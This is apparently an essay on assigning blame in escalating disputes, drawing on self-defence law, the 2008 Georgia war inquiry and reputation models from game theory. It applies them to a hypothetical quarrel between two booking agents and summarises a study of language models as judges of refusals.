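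Fairall kept a bow up there, and he shot an arrow into the dark, hitting Gleghorn in the back. Fairall then left the bow behind, swung down and tried to put out the fire with his hands. Gleghorn beat him, breaking his jaw and knocking out at least six teeth.

The jury convicted Gleghorn of simple assault, a minor offence, and of battery causing serious injury. Gleghorn appealed, arguing that the two verdicts were inconsistent. He said that if his attack before the arrow was only a simple assault, Fairall had no right to respond with deadly force, so Gleghorn was entitled to use deadly force in return.

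The court agreed that the victim of a simple assault may not respond with sudden deadly force, and that an aggressor who faces such a response need not withdraw before defending himself. But it upheld the conviction, because the jury could have rejected Gleghorn's defence on either of two grounds. First, Fairall may reasonably have believed that his life was in danger. The right to self-defence depends on how things reasonably appear to the defender, so Gleghorn would then never have acquired that right, even if he secretly intended less harm. Second, even if the arrow was excessive and Gleghorn was entitled to respond, he went on beating Fairall long after Fairall had stopped being a danger.

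The court did not have to decide whether the arrow was justified, because the beating was wrong either way. Fairall's vandalism, which had started the trouble, played no part in the court's reasoning about who could use force. Similarly, a checker can sometimes reach a firm verdict on a late step while leaving an earlier one open.

California's standard jury instruction still includes the exception for sudden deadly force. According to the California Court of Appeal's *People v. Quesada* (2016), the instruction also applies the exception to people who agreed to fight each other.

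### Provocation as a partial defence

A person who kills in anger can sometimes argue provocation without claiming self-defence. In common-law countries, provocation traditionally reduced murder to manslaughter if the killer had lost self-control and a reasonable person might have too. English courts developed the rule in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries, when murder carried a mandatory death sentence. In 2010 England replaced it with a more precisely worded defence of loss of control. The Model Penal Code has a broader test of extreme mental or emotional disturbance.

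This defence lessens the killer's guilt but does not make the killing right. People may generally resist an attack that the law only partly excuses, but they may not fight back against justified force. If a man insults a stranger who then comes at him with a knife, the insult may reduce the stranger's guilt, but it does not give the stranger a right to stab him. The rules for provokers determine whether the man may use force to protect himself.

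Critics say that the defence blames victims and expects too little self-control. In Australia, it has succeeded mainly when men killed over a partner's infidelity and when the victim had made a non-violent homosexual advance. B's firm would have difficulty using the defence at the dock, because it is a concession to human anger and it is not clear what anger would mean in a booking program.

The person who started a fight can sometimes get a similar reduction. Under one form of *imperfect self-defence*, someone who provokes a fight and then has to kill to survive is guilty of manslaughter rather than murder. Robinson (1985), in *Causing the Conditions of One's Own Defense*, criticises this compromise because it treats someone who carelessly started the fight like someone who knowingly ran the risk. He also sees no reason to limit the compromise to homicide.

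### House paint, buses and fist fights

Robinson surveyed the American state statutes in force in the mid-1980s and found that many restricted the right to self-defence too much. In Texas, people lost that right if they had provoked the other person's unlawful force. Robinson imagines a man who paints his house a colour that upsets his neighbour so much that the neighbour attacks him. Read literally, the Texas statute left the man with no right to defend himself.

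Judges would probably still let the house painter claim self-defence. In 1963 the Arizona Supreme Court reversed the conviction of a man who had quarrelled with another man over a dice game at a club, returned to the club, and later killed him. The court held that someone could lose the right to self-defence through an act only if it was "willingly and knowingly calculated to lead to conflict". Robinson replies that a statute is bad if judges have to rewrite it. A program applying the Texas wording would be even less likely than a judge to add the missing condition. Without that condition, it would find that A had provoked B simply by booking free slots.

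Other states removed the right to self-defense only from initial aggressors, which protected the house painter but not everyone who deserved protection. Suppose a passenger pushes someone aside to board a bus first, and the other person pulls out a gun. As the initial aggressor, the passenger could not defend himself unless he withdrew, and he might not have time. Robinson asks why an aggressor should regain the right when he has given up and the response is therefore unnecessary, but not when the response is wildly disproportionate. Iowa's statute restored the right in both situations, but in the second the aggressor had to reasonably believe he was in danger of death or serious injury.

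A third group of statutes applied to people who provoked an attack as an excuse to hurt the attacker. Under most of them, someone who taunted a man in the hope of a fist fight lost his whole defence, even if the man unexpectedly tried to kill him. If the taunter then killed the man to save his own life, he was liable for murder, although he had planned only a brawl. In most of these states, he could not regain his defence by withdrawing.

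The Model Penal Code avoids this result by taking away the right to self-defence only from people who provoke an attack in order to cause death or serious injury. But this means someone who recklessly provokes a deadly attack, without wanting one, keeps the full right to self-defence. Robinson thinks such a person could fairly be charged with reckless homicide.

### Judging each act at its own time

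Robinson would keep the defence for the later act and punish the earlier one according to what the person knew and intended at the time. He imagines a man who starts a forest fire that threatens a town to have an excuse to burn his enemy's farm as a firebreak. Once the fire is spreading, burning the farm is the right thing to do. If the law denied the man a defence for burning it, he would have less reason to save the town, the farmer could lawfully stop him, and a neighbour helping him would be acting lawfully while he committed a crime. Robinson would instead punish him for starting the fire, taking into account his plan to destroy the farm.

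Judging each act separately also works when the later act is self-defence, because a schemer can still be blamed for setting it up. In *Causing the Conditions of One's Defense*, Alexander (2011) describes Bertha, who writes to Ben that she will kill him the first time she sees him. When they meet, Ben fears for his life and reaches for his gun, as she had hoped, and she shoots him first. Alexander thinks the law might excuse the shot, because by then Ben really was about to kill her. But she is highly culpable for sending the letter and for never telling Ben that it was a trick.

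One difficulty is that a court has to establish what Bertha was thinking when she wrote the letter, possibly weeks before the shooting. Robinson acknowledges that his proposed statutes would be complicated and would raise such problems of proof. Ferzan objects to the theory itself and holds that provokers need their own rule of forfeiture.

Alexander holds that the outcome does not affect Bertha's culpability, so she is equally culpable whether Ben dies or escapes unhurt. This is also a problem for a checker who has to divide losses, because there is no loss to divide if Ben escapes unhurt.

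### The war in Georgia, one act at a time

The European inquiry into the 2008 war between Georgia and Russia judged states in much the same way. The Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on the Conflict in Georgia (2009) had a core team of three under the Swiss diplomat Heidi Tagliavini, and it hired about 20 experts. It sent questionnaires to Georgia, Russia and the breakaway regions of South Ossetia and Abkhazia, visited the area, and interviewed officials and witnesses. It had no access to intelligence reports or to satellite images from intelligence sources. The five days of fighting killed about 850 people and drove more than 100,000 from their homes.

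The mission first examined the events that preceded the war. Russia had given passports to most people in the two breakaway regions, which the mission called an open challenge to Georgian sovereignty, and had trained and equipped the regions' forces. In the summer of 2008 Georgian and South Ossetian forces exchanged mortar and heavy artillery fire, and by early August the South Ossetian authorities were evacuating civilians. The mission did not accept this history as a justification for starting a war, and it judged the main uses of force separately.

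| Act | Lawful? | The mission's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Threats of force by all sides before the war | No | The UN Charter forbids threats as well as force |
| Georgia's overnight shelling of Tskhinvali, the South Ossetian capital | No | Even as an answer to attacks on Georgian villages, it was neither necessary nor proportionate |
| South Ossetian resistance to the Georgian assault | Yes | Self-defence, though this did not cover attacks on ethnic Georgians |
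| Russia's immediate defence of its peacekeepers in Tskhinvali | Yes, if Georgia had attacked them | Russia could use force in proportion to the attack |
| Russia's advance deep into Georgia | No | It went far beyond any threat to the peacekeepers |
| Georgia's resistance to that advance | Yes | Self-defence |
| The Abkhaz attack on the upper Kodori Valley, with Russian support | No | It broke a 1994 ceasefire agreement, and none of the four reasons the Abkhaz gave was valid |

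Georgia was therefore the aggressor on the first night but was lawfully defending itself within days. The mission wrote that the pattern of legitimate and illegitimate action had "turned around" because Russia's response was out of proportion, which is the issue in the second question of the criminal procedure. A criminal court might also have considered whether Georgia had withdrawn from the fight. On 10 August Georgia declared a unilateral ceasefire, and by that night most of its troops had left South Ossetia. Russian troops followed them and went further into Georgia.

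Russia also said that it was advancing to stop a genocide. Russian officials at first said about 2,000 civilians had been killed in South Ossetia but later reduced the figure to 162, and the mission found no evidence of genocide by Georgia. Russia claimed to be protecting its citizens too, but the mission held that most of the people with new Russian passports were still legally Georgian. Even a right to rescue citizens abroad would not have covered a campaign across much of Georgia. Russia could not justify the campaign as a humanitarian intervention either, because it had consistently rejected that justification for NATO's war over Kosovo.

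The mission had to use judgment to divide the conflict into steps, and it conceded that it was not easy to say where Russia's lawful defence ended and its unlawful campaign began. A checker who judges a fight step by step also has to decide where one step ends and the next begins, much as the quarrelling couples did.

### How the governments and critics responded

EurasiaNet's *EU report pins blame on both Georgia and Russia for 2008 war* (2009) described "selective satisfaction" in both capitals. Civil Georgia's *Russian MFA on War Report* (2009) quotes Russia's Foreign Ministry as saying that any thinking person would conclude from the report that Georgia had unleashed the aggression. The ministry called the finding of disproportionate force artificial and said that Russia had to destroy positions in Georgia from which Georgian forces were attacking South Ossetia. It blamed the report's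 "ambiguous" passages on the politics of EU member states. RIA Novosti's *Russia officials welcome EU war report, dismiss criticism* (2009) reported that other Russian officials and politicians also welcomed the report and rejected its criticism.

Gaprindashvili (2009), in *Statement of the Permanent Representative of Georgia to the OSCE*, said that Georgia agreed with the mission's main findings and accused Russia of ignoring 99% of them. But he was also selective, claiming that the mission had confirmed a Russian invasion before Georgia took military action. The mission had found signs that some Russian troops and volunteers were in South Ossetia by then, but not enough evidence to support Georgia's claim of a large-scale incursion.

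Abashidze, an analyst, told The Messenger, an English-language newspaper in Georgia, that Georgia and Russia would both use the EU report as propaganda until the euphoria passed. Outsiders also simplified it. Iliopoulos (2009) wrote in *EU Report Targets Both Sides in Georgia-Russia Conflict* that the report appeared to have settled which side started the war, and then mentioned the long period of tension.

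Georgia's official position later changed. In a 470-page report, a parliamentary commission of the ruling party, Georgian Dream, blamed its political opponents, former president Mikheil Saakashvili and his allies, for provoking the war (Mchedlidze, 2025, *Georgian Dream Presents Report Labeling Rose Revolution a Coup*). According to JAMnews' *‘We’ve waited 17 years’*, the opposition considers the commission illegitimate, and six opposition leaders went to jail for refusing to cooperate with it.

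Legal scholars have criticised the 2009 findings on other grounds. The UN Charter forbids states to use force in their international relations, but Georgia shelled a town inside its own borders, and almost no country recognised South Ossetia as a state. The mission argued that Georgia had accepted the prohibition in agreements about South Ossetia, including those of 1992 and 1996. Critics reply that a government can break such an agreement without breaking the Charter's rule. Some also think the law was too unsettled to justify condemning many of Russia's actions.

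The findings about the peacekeepers are hard to reconcile. The mission held that Georgia's use of force against them was illegal, but it also said it could neither confirm nor refute the two sides' accounts of the attack. Gaprindashvili quoted the same admission from the report's second volume. The finding that Russia's first response was lawful therefore depends on an attack that the mission never confirmed.

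These criticisms weaken different parts of the mission's findings. If Georgia did not attack the peacekeepers, Russia loses its justification for the first phase, and the finding against its later advance becomes stronger. If the Charter did not apply to the shelling of Tskhinvali, the verdict on Georgia's opening attack has to be reconsidered, but Russia's march on Georgian towns is still not a proportionate defence of peacekeepers. If the mission had given a single verdict on the whole war, critics who refuted one part could have claimed to have refuted all of it.

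### A's reply at the dock

At the dock, B was the initial aggressor, because the bookings that provoked it were lawful.

A's reply at step 3 cost B's firm 40, twice the loss of 20 that it answered. The ratio counts against the reply, but even a reply costing 20 would have been retaliation, because defensive force has to prevent harm and B had already finished cancelling. Taking four slots from B did not give A back its two. A also had milder options, such as rebooking the two slots if they were still free or asking the dock's owner to restore them.

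Now suppose B was still cancelling when A replied. A had four bookings left, worth 40 at 10 each. A reply that caused B a loss of 40 would have matched the loss A was facing, and might have been justified if it would have stopped B and no less harmful reply would have. So a checker judging step 3 needs to know what B was about to do as well as what it had done. Evidence that B had more cancellation commands waiting to run would help A's case, provided that A knew about them.

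Some legal systems do allow a measured reply to a wrong that has already happened. Under articles that the UN's International Law Commission adopted in 2001, a state may respond to another's breach by suspending one of its own obligations. The response must aim to make the other state comply and must be proportionate to the injury. If the dock had a similar rule, A might have been allowed to hold two of B's slots until B restored the two it had cancelled. Holding four would be harder to defend. A's firm might say that an equal reply would not deter B, because B could expect some of its cancellations to go unpunished. But B could use the same reasoning to justify an even larger reply to A.

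At step 4, B had not withdrawn, and an increase from 20 to 40 is not comparable to a jump from minor to deadly force, so B would probably still be the aggressor under California's rules. The Model Penal Code's drafters might have let B take necessary steps against further unlawful cancellations. But B had only two bookings left to protect, worth 20, and locking the system cost the two firms 200. Step 4 was unjustified under either approach, so the checker does not have to choose between them.

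### When the checker must name one party

Separate verdicts also give both sides a reason to stop. If the first breach settled the blame for everything afterwards, B would get no extra blame for escalating after step 2, and A could retaliate as much as it liked without being blamed. If each retaliation doubled the previous harm, an initial loss of 20 would lead to a loss of 640 at the fifth retaliation, and a checker who looked only for the first breach would still blame B for all of it.

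Separate verdicts can lead directly to a settlement. If each firm pays for the harm its agent's unjustified acts did to the other, B's firm owes 120 for steps 2 and 4 and A's firm owes 40 for step 3, so B's firm pays A's firm 80. After the payment, each firm's loss equals the cost of its own agent's breaches, which is 40 for A's firm and 220 for B's. The calculation leaves out any liability A has for provoking step 2.

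But some checkers have to name one party. A monitoring program may be able to suspend only one of two agents, and a conflict database may have only one column for the party at fault. Such a checker needs a rule for combining the verdicts, and different rules can blame different parties. At the dock, B committed the first, the most harmful and the last breach, so a rule based on any of these blames B. In the fist fight, a rule that blames the first breach picks the man who threw the first punch, while a rule that blames the most dangerous unjustified act picks the other man, who battered the first man's head against the floor. In the Georgia case, judging by the opening attack puts the blame on Georgia, while judging by the extent of the excess puts it on Russia.

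Naming only B also hides A's breach. A's firm could take the verdict as approval of step 3 and leave its agent free to retaliate at double the cost next time. Naming both would avoid this, but it would treat A's 40 the same as B's 220.

A checker that judges every step does more work and has more chances to make a mistake. If it judges each step correctly 90% of the time, and its mistakes are independent, it will get all four steps at the dock right only about 66% of the time. A checker that names only one party might be right more often, partly because it can reach the right name for the wrong reasons. Judging every step also lets the parties pick out the verdicts they like, as Georgia and Russia did.

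A checker who has to name one party should at least choose the rule for combining the step verdicts in advance, as with the starting point, and publish those verdicts with the result. A's firm would then learn that B was mainly at fault, and also that its own agent had cost B's firm 40 without justification.

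## Keeping a running record of who is in the wrong

The two booking agents will meet again next week, and a checker that oversees many such pairs cannot investigate every quarrel. Game theorists have studied a method that takes much less work. The checker labels each party's *standing* as good or bad and updates the labels after every move. A party in good standing may retaliate against a party in bad standing without losing its own good standing, so the checker can tell retaliation from initiation without rereading the log.

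### How one mistake becomes a feud

The method comes from work on the *prisoner's dilemma*, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or to defect. In a common version, each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing. Defecting scores more whatever the other player does, so two players who follow their own interests end up with 1 point each instead of 3. In the repeated game, the same two players play many rounds, and each can respond to what the other did earlier.

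One way to respond is *tit for tat*, which Axelrod (2000) gives as an example of a reciprocating strategy. The player cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. Tit for tat earned the highest average score in Axelrod's computer tournaments, according to *Co-operation and limited rationality*, a text from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization.

Tit for tat copes badly with mistakes. Suppose X and Y both play it, and X defects by accident in round 2. In round 3, Y copies that defection while X copies Y's earlier cooperation. In round 4 they swap roles, and they keep taking turns to defect. Each now averages 2.5 points a round instead of 3. Further accidents can restore cooperation or tip both players into defecting together, and in the long run the average falls to 2.25. Like the quarrelling couples, each player can truthfully say they were only answering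 the other's last move.

### The standing rule

In 1986 the economist Robert Sugden proposed a repair, now usually called *contrite tit for tat*. Both players start in good standing. A player defects only when it is in good standing and the other is not, and cooperates the rest of the time. Boerlijst, Nowak and Sigmund (1997), in *Equal Pay for all Prisoners / The Logic of Contrition*, set out how the labels change:

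- A party that cooperates is in good standing afterwards.
- A party that defects keeps its good standing if it was in good standing before the move and the other party was not. This is a *justified defection*.
- Any other defection leaves the party in bad standing.

X defects by accident in round 2 while Y is in good standing, so X falls into bad standing. In round 3, X cooperates to make amends and Y defects. Y's defection is justified, so Y stays in good standing, and X's cooperation restores X's good standing. In round 4, both are in good standing and cooperate.

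Boerlijst and colleagues compare this with two other strategies that recover from mistakes. A player using *Pavlov* cooperates if both players made the same move in the previous round, and defects otherwise. A player using *Remorse* cooperates if it was in bad standing or if both players cooperated in the previous round. The table shows the effects of X's mistake when both players use the same strategy. C means cooperate, D means defect, and X's move comes first. Without the mistake, each player would have earned 12 points over these four rounds.

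| Strategy | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 | Points for X and Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit for tat | D, C | C, D | D, C | C, D | 10 and 10 |
| Contrite tit for tat | D, C | C, D | C, C | C, C | 11 and 11 |
| Pavlov | D, C | D, D | C, C | C, C | 12 and 7 |
| Remorse | D, C | C, D | D, D | C, C | 9 and 9 |

Pavlov restores cooperation as fast as contrite tit for tat, and neither player has to keep a record of who was at fault. But only Y loses points from X's mistake under Pavlov, whereas each player loses one point under contrite tit for tat, because Y's justified defection wins back most of what Y lost.

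Sugden regarded a single round of reparation as a convention, so a group could settle on two or three rounds instead. If reparations are too light, players gain by defecting deliberately. If they are too heavy, a player who defected by mistake may keep defecting rather than try to regain good standing, especially when the game is likely to end soon.

A label can also hold information that a limited log loses. In a long feud of alternating defections, only the player who started it is repeatedly in the wrong, and the other player's defections are all justified. A checker that reads only the last hundred moves sees a regular pattern and can't tell which player started it. Boerlijst and colleagues point out that no finite memory of moves can replace standing, because the original defection may have happened before the memory begins. The checker has to keep the labels from the start, since it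 can't recover them from a log that has lost its beginning.

### How well the rule holds up

A strategy is *evolutionarily stable* if, once everyone uses it, any small group that switches to another strategy does worse. Sugden showed that contrite tit for tat has this property when players sometimes make the wrong move by accident. The argument is short if we use the points above and assume the game is likely to continue. Suppose the other player is contrite.

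- If both players are in good standing, a deliberate defection earns 5 and then 0 in the round of amends. Cooperating earns 3 and 3.
- If I am in bad standing, making amends earns 0 and then 3. Refusing earns 1 now, and I still have to make amends later.
- If only the other player is in bad standing, defecting earns 5 and cooperating earns 3. My standing is good either way.
- If both of us are in bad standing, the other player will cooperate, and defecting again earns 5 and then 0 against 3 and 3.

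The strategy prescribes the best move in every case. Tit for tat does not always do so, because a player whose opponent has just defected does better to cooperate than to retaliate and start a feud.

This result depends on accidents, as the title of a 1989 paper by the anthropologist Robert Boyd, *Mistakes Allow Evolutionary Stability in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma Game*, suggests. If nobody makes mistakes, a player who always cooperates does exactly as well as a contrite one. FAO notes that the game theorist Ken Binmore raised this objection to Sugden's wider class of reciprocating strategies. Once players sometimes make mistakes, a player who always cooperates loses 2 points whenever the other player is in bad standing.

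The other two strategies are stable only for some payoffs. In long games, Pavlov is stable if a lone defection followed by mutual defection earns less than two rounds of cooperation, and Remorse is stable if that sequence earns more. With the points above, the two totals are equal, at 5 + 1 and 3 + 3. Boerlijst and colleagues therefore ran simulations with the reward for a lone defector set below and above 5, at 3.5 and 5.5. Each run began with a population that always defected. Random new strategies appeared occasionally, and high-scoring strategies spread. The table shows how 100 runs ended at each reward, counting close variants together with the pure strategy.

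| Strategy at the end | Reward 3.5 | Reward 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Contrite tit for tat | 71 | 79 |
| Pavlov | 20 | 0 |
| Remorse | 0 | 21 |
| Weakling | 9 | 0 |

Contrite tit for tat wins most runs, but partly because it has more variants that do about as well. Neither it nor Remorse has an advantage when they compete directly. *Weakling* cooperates only when in bad standing. Two players who use it alternate between mutual cooperation and mutual defection and average 2 points, so an accurate record of standing doesn't help players who respond to it perversely.

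The two sides also need compatible rules. Contrite tit for tat and Pavlov each recover from mistakes when playing a copy of themselves, but when they play each other at the lower reward, both average only 2 points. If A followed one rule and B the other, they could stay in conflict for a long time even though both programs were working correctly.

In another version of the game, where the players take turns as the agents do at the dock, every simulation ended with contrite tit for tat or a mixture of its variants. All these results require both players to see each move correctly, a condition the next section drops.

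### The dock log under the rule

Every act has to be classified as cooperation or defection before the rule can assign standing. Steps 2 to 4 at the dock are clearly defections, but step 1 could be either. The table gives A's standing, then B's, after each step.

| Step | If step 1 counts as cooperation | If step 1 counts as defection |
|---|---|---|
| Start | good, good | good, good |
| 1. A books every free slot | good, good | bad, good |
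| 2. B cancels two bookings | good, bad | bad, good |
| 3. A cancels four bookings | good, bad | bad, good |
| 4. B locks the system | good, bad | bad, good |

If the booking counts as cooperation, B is the initiator and A's reply is justified. If it counts as defection, A is the initiator, and B's cancellation and lock are both justified. If each firm again pays for its agent's unjustified harm, B's firm owes 120 in the first case, and A's firm owes 40 in the second. Changing the label on step 1 therefore shifts 160 from one firm to the other. The rule takes that label as given, so someone still has to choose the baseline.

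Someone also has to choose where the record starts, because the rule assumes that both parties begin in good standing. Suppose the baseline is a duty to leave half of the free slots, and the record starts the week before, when B booked ten of the twelve. B is then in bad standing, which justifies A's full booking. But if B later took its six slots for the coming week while all twelve were free, it kept to the duty, and a checker who counts that as a move would restore B's good standing before step 1. A's booking is then unjustified again. One cooperative act restores a party's good standing, however much harm the party did before. This stops parties from using old grievances to justify new attacks, but A's firm may never recover the 30 it lost in the week B booked ten slots.

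Under the rule, the size of each act also makes no difference. In the first column, A keeps its good standing although its reply cost twice as much as the act it answered. A would have kept it even if it had cancelled all of B's bookings or locked the system. In the second column, B's lock counts as justified although it cost the two firms 200 and was a response to a loss of 40. The prisoner's dilemma has only one size of defection, so it cannot represent escalation. Defecting in that game also always benefits the defector, whereas the lock cost B's own firm 100.

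A checker could add a cap, so that a defection is justified only if it harms the other side no more than the act it answers. A would then lose its good standing at step 3. If step 1 counted as defection, B would lose its standing at step 2, because the log records no harm from the booking. Both agents would finish in bad standing under either classification, and contrite tit for tat would have both cooperate on their next moves. The classification would still decide who lost good standing first, but it would matter much less. However, the checker would have to measure harm, and the 1997 proof does not cover the amended rule.

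### Records for a whole group

Now suppose 20 firms share the dock and any two seldom deal with each other twice. A firm that wrongs another may never meet it again, so others have to respond on the victim's behalf. Researchers call this *indirect reciprocity*. They usually model it as a *donation game*, in which one party can give up something to provide another with a larger benefit, and observers then update the donor's reputation.

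The simplest rule for observers is *image scoring*, which gives donors a good reputation for helping and a bad one for refusing. *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (2026) explains that this rule cannot distinguish a refusal that punishes a bad recipient from one that exploits a good recipient. Suppose firm D declines to lend a slot to a firm that keeps cancelling other people's bookings. D gets a bad reputation, and other firms that then refuse D get bad reputations too. Firms would do better to help everyone, including the firm that cancels bookings. *Social norms and group-bounded indirect reciprocity* reports that later theorists found image scoring could not keep cooperation stable once donors sometimes failed to give the help they intended. Observers therefore need to know the recipient's standing too, so that they can judge whether a refusal was justified.

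In 2004 Hisashi Ohtsuki and Yoh Iwasa searched all the rules of this kind. They paired 16 ways of acting with 256 ways of judging, which gives 4,096 combinations, and found eight that were both stable and highly cooperative. These are the *leading eight*. They all agree on the following points:

- Helping someone in good standing earns good standing.
- Refusing someone in good standing earns bad standing.
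- A party in good standing that refuses someone in bad standing stays in good standing.

They differ only on three other yes-or-no questions, so there are eight of them. The table gives the donor's new standing and is drawn from the full list in *Response of social norms to individual differences in error-proneness* (Le and Baek, 2025).

| Norm | Good donor helps bad recipient | Bad donor helps bad recipient | Bad donor refuses bad recipient |
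|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | good | good | bad |
| L2, consistent standing | bad | good | bad |
| L3, simple standing | good | good | good |
| L4 | good | bad | good |
| L5 | bad | good | good |
| L6, stern judging | bad | bad | good |
| L7, staying | good | bad | bad |
| L8, judging | bad | bad | bad |

L1 is the rule of contrite tit for tat, entry by entry, applied to a group.

The 2004 search covered only the donation game. *Cooperation thrives when moral judgment matches moral conduct* (Peña, Garcia and Handfield, 2026) tested 1,048,576 combinations across three families of games: the prisoner's dilemma; the *stag hunt*, in which each player does best to match the other's move; and the *snowdrift game*, also called chicken, in which the best reply to a defection is to cooperate. The end of the dock quarrel looks more like chicken than the prisoner's dilemma, because B would have lost less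 by accepting the cancellations than by locking the system.

Peña and colleagues found that the most stable systems are *consistent*, meaning that observers approve of exactly those who follow the group's strategy. When errors are very rare, the only cooperative systems that are stable in every game they considered are those that combine consistent judgement with the contrite strategy. L2 is the only member of the leading eight that does this.

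The difference between L1 and L2 matters to anyone who wants to calm a quarrel. Under L2, a party loses its good standing by cooperating with a party in bad standing. If A had overlooked B's cancellation and gone on cooperating, L2 would have put A in the wrong, but L1 would not. L1 fails in some stag hunts, where people who cooperate with everyone can spread, but Peña and colleagues find it stable in prisoner's dilemmas and snowdrift games. For a dock like this one, L1 is probably the better choice.

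Stability is also a poor guide to who deserves blame. A norm is stable if people have no reason to abandon it, even if it assigns blame unfairly. In one of the consistent systems, a party in bad standing defects against everybody and regains its good name by doing so. Peña and colleagues compare this system to honour cultures, where people must answer an insult to keep others' respect. It is stable in every snowdrift game and stag hunt they studied. Boerlijst and colleagues recommended treating "good" and "bad" as arbitrary tags, because many other tagging schemes would probably be stable too.

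### When observers keep separate records

The results for the leading eight assume that everyone agrees on each party's standing, but in practice observers may form their own opinions. *Indirect reciprocity with private, noisy, and incomplete information* (2018) found that most of the leading eight stop being stable when opinions are private and observers sometimes misread an act. *Quantitative social norms favor the evolution of cooperation*, from the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, describes how one disagreement can lead to others. Once Alice and Charlie disagree about Bob, they may also disagree about whether someone was right to refuse to help him, and then about each other.

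Strict norms suffer most when observers disagree about who is good. Under stern judging, a party that helps someone it considers good looks bad to every observer who considers the recipient bad. *Evolutionary stability of cooperation in indirect reciprocity under noisy and private assessment* (2023) calculates that followers of the norm then regard each other as good only half the time, the same rate as for constant defectors, so the record no longer distinguishes the two groups.

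Missing information does much less damage than disagreement. In the model in *Incomplete Reputation Information and Punishment in Indirect Reciprocity* (2025), observers who miss some acts cooperate as much as observers who see them all, and the same norms are stable. If observers see only half of the acts, each act is half as likely to affect a reputation, but a reputation lasts twice as long, so the two effects cancel.

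Careless observers can also skew the record in one direction. Le and Baek gave each member of a simulated population of 100 a different chance, from 0 to 50%, of recording the wrong verdict. Under five of the leading eight, L1 to L5, members who made more errors thought worse of everyone else. Their formula for simple standing predicts that an observer who never errs regards others as good 75% of the time, falling towards 50% for one who judges at random. L8 usually does badly under private judgement, but Le and Baek argue that it resists such errors best, because it heavily punishes the people who make them.

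A 2026 study in PNAS found a way to make private opinions converge. According to Kobe University (2026), Yukari Jessica Tham and colleagues let observers update their opinion of the recipient as well as the donor. They tested more than a million combinations of norms and found 61 that were stable and highly cooperative, all of which updated the recipient's reputation in some way. Under one especially effective rule, observers judge recipients as good if they receive help and bad if they are refused it.

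Observers who follow that rule agree more often because they copy how others treat a person. This copying is a serious defect when assigning blame, because being wronged would lower the victim's standing. At the dock, B's cancellation would count against A. Tham acknowledges that the same tendency could contribute to exclusion and bullying. A checker can get agreement with less harm to the victim by publishing a single record for everyone to use, if the record is accurate.

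### Language models as judges of a refusal

Software that keeps such a record may use a language model to decide whether each refusal was justified. Pires, Samson and colleagues (2026), in *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation*, gave 21 models 43,200 short cases in which a donor helped or refused to help a recipient. Each prompt included the reputation that the model had supposedly given the recipient earlier, and the model then judged the donor. When the recipient had a good reputation, all but one of the models approved of helping and disapproved of refusing. Their verdicts varied widely when the recipient had a bad reputation, especially on refusals.

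Pires and colleagues then simulated populations of 100 people who all accepted the judgments made under a given norm. Recipients gained five times what helpers gave up, and errors were rare. The table shows how often people cooperated when reputations were public. Under all four norms, helping a recipient with a good reputation is judged good, and refusing to help one is judged bad.

| Norm | Helping a bad recipient | Refusing a bad recipient | Cooperation |
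|---|---|---|---|
| Stern judging | bad | good | 96% |
| Simple standing | good | good | 75% |
| Image scoring | good | bad | 51% |
| Shunning | bad | bad | 24% |

Most models fell between image scoring and simple standing, and newer and larger ones tended to be closer to simple standing. Llama 3.3 70B was close to stern judging and produced the most cooperation when reputations were public, but almost none when they were private. Claude 3.5 Haiku was close to image scoring and produced only moderate cooperation, but lost much less of it when reputations were private.

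In an earlier version of the study, Pires, Samson and colleagues (2025) added instructions to some models' prompts. When they told a model that its goal was to maximise cooperation, its verdicts moved towards image scoring, so they depended less on whether a refusal was justified. Image scoring produces less cooperation than simple standing when reputations are public, so the instruction could reduce the cooperation it was meant to increase.

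All the models date from mid-2025 or earlier, and current ones may judge differently. But the pattern suggests a way to test any model before giving it this job. The dock's owner should show it step 3 twice, once with B in bad standing and once with B in good standing, and check whether its verdict on A changes. Cases with an innocent victim are less informative on their own, because nearly every model gets them right.

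## Reaching a verdict when the parties saw different events

Contrite tit for tat ends a feud started by one mistake because both players agree on who made it. But suppose X cooperates in round 2 and Y mistakenly sees a defection. Y puts X in bad standing and defects in round 3. X knows that it cooperated, so it treats Y's defection as an unprovoked attack and defects in round 4, which Y sees as a second attack. From then on they take turns defecting, and each player's own record shows all its defections as justified.

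Y's mistake is a *private misperception*, meaning that Y saw a peaceful act as hostile and X does not know this happened. The same could happen at the loading dock if a fault made B's copy of the booking log show a cancellation that A never made. Each agent could then honestly give a checker a log in which the other started the conflict.

### How one misreading becomes a lasting conflict

Acemoglu and Wolitzky study this problem with a repeated game between two parties. Suppose A and B play it once a week. One of them acts first, either peacefully or with hostility, and the other sees the act and responds. The next week they swap roles. A hostile act always looks hostile, but in this example a peaceful act also looks hostile 5% of the time.

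Each agent is one of two types. A *hostile* agent attacks whatever the other does. A *normal* agent has payoffs like these:

| | Other is peaceful | Other is hostile |
|---|---|---|
| Own act is peaceful | 1 | −0.9 |
| Own act is hostile | 0.5 | 0 |

A normal agent, unlike a player in the prisoner's dilemma, does best when both sides are peaceful, so two normal agents have no reason to fight unless they mistrust each other.

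If A opens with a hostile act, B sees it and replies in kind, so A gets 0. If A opens peacefully, a normal B reads the act correctly 95% of the time and gives A 1, and misreads it 5% of the time and gives A −0.9. A hostile B always gives A −0.9. If A thinks B is hostile with probability m, A's expected payoff from opening peacefully is 0.905(1 − m) − 0.9m. This is above zero, and so better than opening with a hostile act, only if m is below about 50%.

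Both agents are normal, but each begins with a 10% suspicion that the other is hostile. In week 1, A acts peacefully, but B sees a hostile act. Among 1,000 partners like A, B would expect about 100 to be hostile, and all 100 would produce a hostile signal. The other 900 would be normal, and B would misread 45 of them. So 100 of the 145 hostile signals would come from hostile partners, and B's suspicion rises to 69%. B therefore opens week 2 with a hostile act.

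A now sees hostility from B. A knows that it was peaceful itself, but also that B may have misread it in week 1. Of 1,000 partners like B, 100 are hostile. Of the 900 normal ones, 45 would have misread A in week 1 and turned hostile. A would misread about 43 of the remaining 855 in week 2. That makes 188 hostile signals, of which 100 come from hostile partners, so A's suspicion rises to 53%, just above the 50% line even after a generous allowance for error.

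| Week | Who opens | The act | What the other sees | The other's suspicion afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | Peaceful | Hostile | B: 69% |
| 2 | B | Hostile | Hostile | A: 53% |
| 3 | A | Hostile | Hostile | B: 69% |
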